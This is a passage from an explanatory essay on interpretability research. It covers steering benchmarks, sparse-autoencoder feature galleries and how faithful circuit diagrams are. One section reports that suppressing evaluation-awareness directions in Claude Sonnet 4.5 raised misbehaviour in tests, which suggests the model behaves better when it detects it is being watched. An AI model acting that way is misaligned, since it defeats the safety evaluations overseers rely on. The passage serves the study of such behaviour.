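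For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They used half the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to score it, so a method couldn't gain from a strength that happened to suit the test questions. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, relating to the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 in any grade makes the overall score 0. A fluent reply that people enjoyed reading would therefore score 0 if it talked only about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignored the question.

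| Method | Average score | 9B model, layer 20 | 9B model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

LoReFT and LoRA are forms of finetuning that take less compute because they adjust only a small number of values. ReFT-r1, a steering method that Wu and colleagues introduced, learns its direction from labelled examples. Difference in means is the contrastive method from the toy example, and "SAE feature" means steering with the feature whose label supplied the concept. A language model wrote the prompts, producing an instruction for each concept.

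In *AxBench*, prompting had a 94.5% win rate against SAE steering, counting a tie as half a win. The best finetuning method did about as well as prompting on the smaller model, but prompting did better on the larger one. Durmus and colleagues had earlier found steering and ten typed instructions broadly comparable on political questions. *AxBench* is a much larger comparison, so it shifts the evidence considerably towards prompting, at least for bringing a topic into an answer.

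It's less clear that the test was fair to SAEs. The labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, the researchers steer with one concept while the grader looks for another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor scores partly reflect this. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text, but the average score fell slightly, to 0.157, so detecting a concept well evidently did not make a feature good at producing it.

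### Choosing features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that mostly track patterns in the input from features that mostly change the output. Few features do both strongly. Early layers contain more of the first type and late layers more of the second. Labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so someone choosing by label will often pick a feature that hardly affects the model's answer.

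Their remedy is a quick test of each feature's effect. They list the words the feature's direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's final word-scoring step. Then they steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure whether the most likely of those words gains probability. They call the result the feature's output score.

In one of the paper's examples, a feature for the word "primary" responded to the right inputs but had an output score near zero. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strengths and produced "school school school" at high ones. In another, a feature for hair had a high output score, and steering with it led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. These striking examples illustrate the distinction between features that respond to an input and features that affect the output, but the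 evidence for it comes from the tests on random samples of features.

On the *AxBench* concepts for the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave SAE scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the original scores and close to LoRA's at layer 20. Selection explains only part of the gain, because when Arad and colleagues reran the test without it, the scores were 0.293 and 0.387. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came without selection. The researchers suggest that different instructions or an unstable grader may have raised the rerun scores. Whatever the reason, the benchmark can't settle small differences between methods if its scores can more than double on a rerun.

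Even the improved scores are only 51% and 44% of what prompting achieved. They also cover only the concepts whose features passed the selection, while the prompting scores cover all the concepts. In a separate experiment on randomly sampled features, a much looser cut-off of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. If the feature for a concept fails the test, a developer has no feature to steer with but can still use a prompt.

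The output score also favours concepts that show up as particular words, such as hair. A concept like deception might change an answer without making any one word much more likely. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that about a quarter of features in the Gemma-2 models promote a coherent group of words, though the share depends on the thresholds chosen. Removing one of these features changed the score of its main word far more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group. The remaining features may well have effects that a test based on words can't identify.

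Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that poor steering with SAE features was due more to the features' labels than to the features themselves. They took posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and matched SAE features to tags by how well a feature's activity predicted the tag. When they also selected features by output score, steering came close to LoRA on *AxBench*'s scoring system. Dropping the output score made only a modest difference. This somewhat undercuts Arad and colleagues' explanation, since features chosen carefully by their inputs also steered well.

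Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, so the tags are probably easier concepts. Steering still didn't fully match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. This seems a valid objection to using *AxBench* to learn about a model's internals, but it matters little when judging whether steering is useful, because anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as an exercise in "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in production than in research.

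How to choose features for steering remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour were not reliably the best ones to steer with. Results also depend on the layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), researchers discarded features that barely changed the output, then steered with the rest at a range of strengths. In a 9B model, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 failed to respond within that range, compared with 46% at layer 36.

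### Uses that a prompt can't easily replace

Telling a model to discuss a topic is easier than steering it to do so, and works better. Steering has been more useful where an instruction would be awkward or would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the contrastive method to a model's character. The procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait and produces the contrasting activations automatically, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from human preferences. The researchers' summary, also titled *Persona vectors*, describes vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. The researchers used these vectors to monitor changes in a model's character during use, and to predict and control such changes. The experiments involved small open models, including Qwen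 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to The Decoder.

Preventative steering pushes a model towards a bad trait during finetuning so that the model doesn't learn the trait from the training data. Suppose the data would move the model's activations two units towards sycophancy. If a steering vector already supplies those two units, the weights don't have to change to produce them. The developer removes the vector after training, and ideally the model is no more sycophantic than before. A typed instruction might have a similar effect, but the vector lets the developer set the strength of the push precisely.

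Researchers recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam also used in Anthropic's 29-feature evaluation. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out that the checks behind this recommendation measured only capability. They tested the method with sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models and added three safety benchmarks. Preventative steering changed how the models refused requests, and the size of the change depended on the trait. Tang and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown the method to be neutral for safety. A developer who used it to prevent sycophancy would need to test refusals separately.

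A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, and telling it "this is not a test" could easily make it more likely to suspect one. Steering has also helped evaluators with this problem. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, researchers describe suppressing internal directions associated with recognising a scenario as artificial or as an evaluation. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour.

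This inference needs a control, such as equally large pushes in random directions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 scenarios normally and in 10 of 100 after the suppression. If the random pushes also produce about 10 cases, the disturbance alone could explain the rise. If they produce 2 or 3, the direction itself probably matters, though it might affect caution in general as well as awareness of the test, much as the "gender bias awareness" feature changed the score for age bias. If the suppression produced no rise, that wouldn't show the model is safe, because a vector can fail or have the reverse effect on a large share of inputs.

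Still, steering doesn't need to be as reliable in an experiment of this kind as it does in a product. No customer has to rely on the steered model, and a measurable average effect over many scenarios can be informative even if the vector fails on some of them.

### What the early examples foretold

Turner and colleagues hoped that activation addition might bring out abilities that prompting couldn't, that later methods might supply a general vector for being helpful, and that steering could even fully counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Tests since then have given little support to steering as a general means of control. The love–hate example was never much evidence for reliable control, which depends on how a vector behaves across all the inputs the paper didn't show.

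They also made a more modest argument, that if adding a direction changes what a model writes, the model must be using information along that direction, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined". The love–hate pair is good evidence for this. The experiments on evaluation awareness follow fairly directly from the argument. They also change a suspected cause inside the model and test for an effect, but use many scenarios instead of one sentence about hate.

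The uses of persona vectors would have been much harder to foresee from steered outputs. Preventative steering applies a vector during training, and the developer turns it off before anyone sees an answer. Monitoring leaves the model unchanged and requires a direction that responds to the right inputs. A vector that turns a hateful sentence into a loving one might still be poor at detecting affection in a user's message, and generating more steered completions would not reveal this.

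## Are the features shown in a gallery typical of the rest?

A feature gallery is a demonstration of detection, but readers who see a page of clear entries may naturally assume that the model's other features are just as clear. That is a typicality claim, and researchers first debated such claims about image classifiers, years before anyone trained an SAE on a chatbot.

### Images made to excite a neuron

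Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert filled the gallery in *Feature Visualization* (2017) with synthetic images. Their method starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. If $\mathbf{p}$ stands for the pixel values, each step is

$$\mathbf{p} \leftarrow \mathbf{p} + \eta\,\nabla_{\mathbf{p}}\left[a(\mathbf{p}) - R(\mathbf{p})\right]$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation, $R$ is a penalty on images that look like noise, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{p}}$ gives the change in the pixels that raises the bracket fastest.

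A neuron might take an image of two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and subtract the second pixel from the first. Without a penalty, the gradient is (1, −1). One step of size 0.1 from uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5), gives (0.6, 0.4) and an activation of 0.2. After five steps the image is (1, 0), white next to black, and the activation has reached its maximum of 1. The neuron evidently responds most strongly to an edge with the bright side on the left.

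A synthetic image should contain only what excites the neuron, whereas a photograph that excites it may show a dog, a lead and a lawn, leaving the viewer to guess which of them matters. In a real network, however, the method produces noisy pictures unless researchers add penalties that favour natural-looking ones. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ask whether the more attractive images still show accurately what the network responds to.

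The images on the cover of *Feature Visualization* are easy to describe. The public collection OpenAI Microscope has images from another network, Inception-v4, and random ones from a deep layer are typically much murkier. This suggests that the cover images aren't typical, but the comparison is by eye and between two different networks, so it isn't conclusive.

Borowski and colleagues tested how well reference images help people predict what excites a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in an image. For each feature map, participants saw nine reference images that excited it strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would give 50%. With synthetic reference images, the ten participants were right 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended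 only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, these fell to about 65% and 73%.

The synthetic images were informative, but the simpler method of showing photographs was more so. The test questions were also photographs, which may have given that method an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. This seems right for most purposes, though the experiment didn't test whether seeing both kinds of image helps more than seeing photographs alone.

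The experiment also compared feature maps hand-picked for their clarity with randomly chosen ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked maps, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either kind of reference image. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the published images were misleadingly good, but it isn't strong. The experiment had only ten participants, and all the hand-picked maps came from one type of branch in the network. Also, one of the two photographs in each question activated the feature map strongly and the other hardly at all. An unclear reference image may be enough to tell such photographs apart and still be useless for predicting anything subtler. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

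### How a gallery entry is made from text

Galleries for language models usually rely on natural examples, which did best in the image experiments. Researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record how active the feature is on every token, and rank the passages by their highest activation. Each entry in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows a few fragments from the top 20 passages, with the active tokens highlighted. Templeton and colleagues also linked each feature's ID number to a larger random sample of its activations.

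If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, 20 passages show a tiny and extreme part of its activity. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by an outside reader, compares naming the Golden Gate feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". By the author's reading of Anthropic's graph, strong activations make up less than 10% of the feature's total, and the model that graded the texts would rate a text with the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge.

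Another researcher replied, much as Templeton and colleagues had argued, that strong activations matter more to the model. This researcher would prefer to weight each activation by its size when calculating how much of a feature's activity fits its label. That is reasonable for finding out what the feature mostly contributes to the model. It is less useful to someone who plans to raise an alarm whenever the feature is active, because weak activations would also trigger the alarm. Setting a high threshold would exclude them, but the alarm would then miss more of the real cases.

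A gallery can't show the cases a feature misses. The ranking includes only passages that activate the feature, so a flattering letter that doesn't activate the flattery feature will never appear, however many passages the researchers print.

The choice of text matters too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an older language model. Some neurons seemed to stand for one simple concept when the sentences came from one dataset and a different concept when they came from another, as did some combinations of neurons. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any common dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

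The illusion can arise if, for example, a neuron adds up how much a sentence is about sport and how many numbers it contains. In a collection of football reports, nearly every sentence has a score in it, so the top sentences differ from the rest mainly in being more about sport. In a collection of company accounts there is no sport, so the top sentences are the ones with the most numbers. A researcher using the football reports would label the neuron "sport", one using the accounts would label it "numbers", and every sentence in each gallery would fit its label. Neither researcher might discover the mistake even with a larger random sample from the same collection, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing a label on several datasets.

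SAE researchers hope that their features are less tangled than BERT's neurons. Still, the training text affects which features exist. A researcher discussing the notes on *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentioned an SAE trained only on chess data, whose features were all about chess.

### The gallery in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Templeton and colleagues were as open about how they selected the rest of their gallery as about the first four features. They found many of the later categories, such as famous people and countries, by manual inspection, and presented them to give a sense of what the dictionary contains.

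The researchers tested at least one hand-picked feature on much more than its top passages. This feature, for errors in code, was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It was also active on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, but not in an English sentence, and it was active on a division by zero. These tests ruled out two simpler labels, "Python errors" and "typos". They didn't show that the feature responds to all errors in code, and the researchers suspected that many other features represent different kinds of error.

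The evidence about typical features comes from random samples. Templeton and colleagues took 100 random features and 100 random neurons and had Claude 3 Opus explain each one based on some of its activations, then use the explanation to predict other activations. The predictions scored significantly higher for features on average. The model also graded the texts that activated features and neurons, and found features more specific. The researchers reached the same view after reading through 50 of each.

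This systematic test supports the claim that features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. But neurons are a weak baseline, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. A feature can be much clearer than the average neuron and still be considerably less clear than the features in the gallery.

Even some of the entries selected for publication are odd. The Rwanda feature isn't active on the word "Rwanda" in the printed fragments. The Margaret Thatcher feature is strongly active on some pieces of her name and only weakly on others, while the Abraham Lincoln feature is remarkably clean. The Rwanda entry may have an innocent explanation. Templeton and colleagues note that many country features respond to descriptions of a country as well as to its name, and another feature might handle the name. But the feature might instead respond to descriptions of small African countries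 in general, and Rwanda might just be the most common one in the training text. We can't tell which explanation is right from the five printed fragments, but running the feature on a similar paragraph about Burundi would help.

A gallery also can't show which concepts are missing from the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To look for a feature, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming the concept, had a model explain the five most active features, and asked a person whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. They repeated the search for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals, and found features for common concepts far more often than for rare ones. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion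 working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Sonnet can still represent such a concept through a combination of broader features, but someone looking for a single feature to monitor wouldn't find it.

In another check described in the notes, the outside reader took 22 features from a list of safety-relevant ones in the smallest dictionary and looked for counterparts among the published features of the largest. Only 7 had one, and the reader concluded that SAEs don't reliably find the same features. A commenter objected that Anthropic had never presented its list as complete, and was 80% confident that a search of the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing 15. The objection is a good one, because the count compares two hand-picked selections and may reflect what Anthropic chose to publish more than what the dictionaries contain.

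### Testing features on texts they ought to detect

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2024) reported that researchers often found a feature active on one prompt but inactive on another that fitted its label equally well, a problem that galleries hide. For example, a "flower" feature might respond to a description of one kind of flower but not another.

To measure how well a feature's top examples represent it, Anthropic had a model write pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible, except that only one involved a given concept, such as photosynthesis, sarcasm or the taste of coffee. The researchers looked for features that were active on only one sentence in a pair. They then showed Claude a feature's top examples and had it guess which sentence had activated the feature. This should be easy if the top examples are a good guide to the feature. Anthropic used the scores mainly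 to compare types of sparse autoencoder (SAE), and asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a colleague at a lab meeting.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested missed cases on a larger scale. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They gave these passages to a language model without a label for the feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity score was the share of the new texts that activated it.

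Their main results come from a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and could test 2,061. Most of these scored well. Of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

To check whether the language model had simply written bad examples, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with genuine activating passages and texts written for other features. People rated 79% of the non-activating texts as indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the genuine passages, so the features had failed to activate on texts that they should have detected.

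*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes this as a problem for "many interpretable features", but the share is about 6%, perhaps lower than that phrase suggests. Some of the 82 features may also have scored 50% or less by chance, because ten texts give only a rough score. A feature that responds to 60% of suitable texts would score that low about 37% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 23 features that scored 20% or less, since the same feature would do so only about 1% of the time.

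There are two reasons to think the problem is bigger than 6%, though. First, the researchers could test only features that were active fairly often and that still responded when their passages were cut to about 20 tokens. Almost 80% of the sample failed one of these conditions, and the rare or context-dependent features among them may well be less reliable. Second, the test measures whether a feature responds to texts like its known examples, which is easier than responding to every instance of a concept. The invented flattery feature detected only a quarter of flattering passages. If its known examples were all gushing, a language model would write ten more gushing passages, and the feature might respond to all ten. It would then score 100% for sensitivity while still missing all the subtler flattery.

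Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 at about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million. A smaller experiment with seven types of SAE on two models showed the same trend. The work on chemical elements and boroughs suggests that capturing rare concepts requires larger dictionaries, so capturing them may mean accepting less sensitive features.

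One known cause of missed cases is feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one already includes its content. Suppose a text about algebra produces the activation (3, 4), where the first number represents mathematics in general and the second algebra in particular. An SAE could represent this as 3 units of a "mathematics" feature, (1, 0), plus 4 units of an "algebra" feature, (0, 1), for a total weight of 7. It could also learn an algebra feature that points along (0.6, 0.8). Five units of this feature reproduce the activation exactly, for a total weight of 5. Training penalises total weight, so it favours the second solution, and the mathematics feature is then inactive on algebra. The mathematics feature's gallery would still look perfect, with passages about geometry and arithmetic, and few readers would notice that algebra was missing. A larger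 dictionary has room for more specific features, which may partly explain why its general features miss more cases.

### Browsing the dictionary and reading a sentence

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that when someone types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, not all of the features that become active have clear explanations. This observation is informal but easy to repeat, and an arbitrary sentence is a fairer sample than a gallery because nobody chose it for its features. The researchers also thought that SAEs find far more structure than chance would produce.

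The second observation concerns averages. Researchers usually summarise a dictionary by giving each feature an interpretability score $s_i$ and taking the plain average over all $M$ features. Smith and colleagues also weight each score by $p_i$, the share of tokens on which the feature is active:

$$\text{plain} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

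Take an invented dictionary of 1,000 features:

| Type | Number of features | Each is active on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 990 | 0.1% of tokens | 0.9 |
| Frequent | 10 | 30% of tokens | 0.1 |

The 990 rare features score 0.9 and the 10 frequent ones score 0.1, so the plain average is (990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 1,000, or 0.89. A gallery drawn at random from this dictionary would show almost nothing but readable features. On a typical token, though, about one rare feature is active (990 × 0.001 = 0.99) along with three frequent ones (10 × 0.3 = 3). Weighted by how often each feature is active, the average is (0.99 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 3.99, or 0.30. Someone trying to understand a sentence would find that about three quarters of the active features made no sense.

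Smith and colleagues imagine an even more misleading SAE, in which nearly all the features detect particular pairs of adjacent words and a small number of unreadable ones reproduce the activations by themselves. The unweighted average of its features' interpretability scores would be excellent, although the readable features would explain almost nothing about the model.

The pattern also occurs in real dictionaries. Smith and colleagues trained several types of SAE with about 131,000 features each on Gemma 2 9B and found that frequent features tended to be less interpretable than rare ones. They then changed the training penalty to discourage features that are active on more than about 10% of tokens. Weighted averages showed a clear pattern across the types of SAE, unlike plain averages, and the new penalty tended to improve on the standard version of the same SAE.

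They were unsure whether this was real progress. A frequent feature that looks meaningless may represent something nobody has understood yet, and removing it would then make the dictionary tidier but less accurate. The new penalty might also split each frequent feature into many rare ones that are equally unreadable. In the invented dictionary, such a split wouldn't raise the weighted average. If each of the ten frequent features became 300 rare ones that still scored 0.1, the average would stay at 0.30.

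The right average depends on the purpose. The plain average suits a researcher who wants to pick a feature from the dictionary and study it, while the weighted average suits an auditor who wants to know what the model is computing on a particular input. The auditor's aim is closer to what people hope for when they look at a gallery. Smith and colleagues recommend publishing both averages.

### Asking the model for the words

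In all these galleries, somebody has to infer a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. Another approach is to have the model describe the feature. Anthropic tried an early version of this in 2024, following earlier work by others. The researchers gave a model the phrase "The meaning of the word X is", added a feature's direction to the activation at the position of "X", and had the model complete the sentence.

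The method worked well for simple features in early layers. For a feature active on the word "big", the model gave "big". Results were mixed for more complex features and depended on how strongly the researchers added the direction. With a feature for the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model gave the meaning as "to go" at a strength of 10 and "the one who is the most powerful" at 60. At 410 it wrote that "he is the greatest of all time". For a feature active on "sheet" in the context of spreadsheets, Claude 3 Sonnet described a thin, flat piece of material. Anthropic found that the method succeeded less often on larger models.

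The Jordan example looks impressive at a strength of 410 only to someone who already knows what the feature responds to. Anyone else would have no reason to prefer that answer to the one at 10. A fair test would set a rule in advance for choosing the strength, apply it to randomly chosen features, and ask people who hadn't seen the activating texts to match each description to the right feature.

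Researchers have continued to develop methods that put activations into words, including natural language autoencoders and Gurnee and colleagues' work on verbalizable representations, both from 2026. A fluent sentence is easier to read than 20 fragments of text but harder to check by eye, because the fragments show something the feature responded to. To find out whether such sentences are generally accurate, researchers would need to score them on randomly drawn activations, including those for which the model produces a dull or baffling description.

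## Do published circuit diagrams describe how a model usually works?

A feature gallery presents parts of a model one at a time, whereas a circuit diagram describes how several parts work together to produce an answer. Readers may assume it describes how the model handles every problem of that kind. How far they are right depends on choices that the diagram doesn't show.

The layers of a language model consist mainly of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process the information at each token separately. Researchers treat these components as points in a network and draw a connection wherever one component's output feeds into another. To find a circuit, they pick a task and a way to score it, write prompts, and remove components or connections to see which ones affect the score. They keep and name the ones that do. Different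 prompts, a different way of removing components, or a different cut-off for which ones to keep can each produce a different diagram of the same model.

### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

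A model gives every candidate for the next token a score, known as a logit. The researchers measured success by subtracting John's logit from Mary's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. This measure is lenient because it ignores every word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports about 80% accuracy for the same model, presumably because it counts any word other than "Mary" as a failure.

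Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. They replaced each head's contribution with the one it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names, kept the heads for which this changed the result most, and then looked for the heads that influenced those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
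- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this information to turn later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads look back at the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more groups help to detect the repeated name. There are also other groups with different roles. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the researchers speculate that this stops the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers take over when the ordinary ones are missing.

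The researchers tested some of these labels separately. When they simulated a name mover head attending to a single name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole diagram by removing every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this property faithfulness. The test left the MLPs in place. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task, so the 26 heads depend on MLPs that the diagram leaves out.

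Wang and colleagues also found that a high faithfulness score can be misleading. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, which was closer than the published circuit came, even though it left out heads that the model can use for the task. They therefore tested whether the circuit and the model still matched after removing the same heads from both. The published circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set, the gap between the circuit and the model rose to as much as 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's whole score.

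Backup heads like these can make removal tests understate a component's importance. When the researchers removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, which might have suggested that name movers hardly matter. *The Hydra Effect* describes the same kind of self-repair, in which a later layer appears to take over the function of a whole layer of attention heads that has been removed.

The best evidence that the diagram captures something real is a successful prediction based on it. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model rated the wrong answer, "John", as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone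 could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the result supports the diagram on sentences outside the original templates.

### Scrubbing away what shouldn't matter

Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that developed a stricter test in the same year, described in *Causal Scrubbing*. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some information doesn't matter at certain points. The test replaces all of that information with activations from other, randomly chosen inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

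The researchers applied the test to induction heads, which predict "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in the earlier example. In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then finds the token marked "Aunt", which is "Sally", and copies it.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* studied a two-layer model on text chosen to favour induction. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the model's prediction loss (lower is better) from 0.160 to 0.213. A complete explanation would recover all of this 0.053 difference, but the standard explanation recovered only 35% of it.

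The separate parts of the explanation did better. The account of what the head copies recovered 90%, the account of how tokens are marked 79%, and the account of how the head selects what to look for 51%. The researchers then allowed for matches over the last three tokens and for several other heads in the first layer, and reached 91%. A more specific version recovered 86%. The standard diagram was therefore roughly right but left out much of what the heads were doing. Some of the people who first described induction heads had guessed a figure close to the 35%, so they evidently didn't think the diagram was complete, but a reader who knew only the diagram could easily have expected more.

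Redwood's other test case was a tiny model that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Redwood proposed that some heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while another checks that no bracket closes before it opens. A broad version of this explanation recovered 88%, or 93% once the researchers added that the counting heads also check the first bracket. The most detailed version recovered 72%.

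Even the 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against a very weak baseline, a model whose answers have been shuffled at random. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, while a rule that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the true share, would have a loss of 0.57. The researchers still thought the explanation meaningful, partly because the model is so confident that each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The scrubbed model does better on accuracy, with 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

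### The same circuit under different tests

The 87% for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the procedure. Scores rose substantially when they removed connections instead of whole heads. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of with averages, or when they removed heads at every position in the sentence. Some combinations scored above 100%, and others scored below 0%, which means the circuit preferred the wrong name.

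A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

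Some of this variation depends on how researchers define the task. In all 15 templates, the next word is a name. A component that signals this has nearly the same output on every sentence, so replacing its output with the average changes little, while replacing it with zero removes the information. Miller and colleagues point out that averages suit a researcher who wants to know how the model predicts one name over another, and zeros suit one who also wants to know how it predicts that a name comes next. Both questions are reasonable, but they can lead to different circuits.

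The circuit also matched the model much better on some prompts than on others. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that variation between prompts is largely benign, because extremely poor scores often come from how the measure is defined. For example, if the model's preference is only 0.01, a circuit with a preference of 1 scores 10,000%. This explains the outliers better than it explains the spread in the middle half.

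Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three formal tests to six circuits. An ideal circuit should outperform the full model as often as the model outperforms it, removing the circuit should leave nothing that helps with the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit for choosing a later year in sentences about how long a war lasted. An induction circuit in a toy model passed two.

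These tests are strict. A circuit that kept exactly 87% of the model's preference on every prompt would fail the first test because it would score lower than the model every time, yet many people would call it a good explanation. In an easier test, the indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections, and around half of those in the circuit for years, without making either circuit less faithful.

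### How much must an explanation recover?

Whether 35% or 87% is a good score depends on what the explanation is for. Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and others debated this in a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The sceptics proposed a threshold of about 99% for large models. By the usual measure, a small model such as GPT-2 already achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because so much of predicting text is basic grammar and common phrases.

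If a crude baseline has a loss of 7, a weak model 3 and a strong model 2, the weak model has made 80% of the improvement from the baseline to the strong model. An explanation of the strong model that recovers 80% of that improvement might therefore cover only what the weak model can do, and none of the abilities that make the strong model worrying. The sceptics estimated, on admittedly rough figures, that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5.

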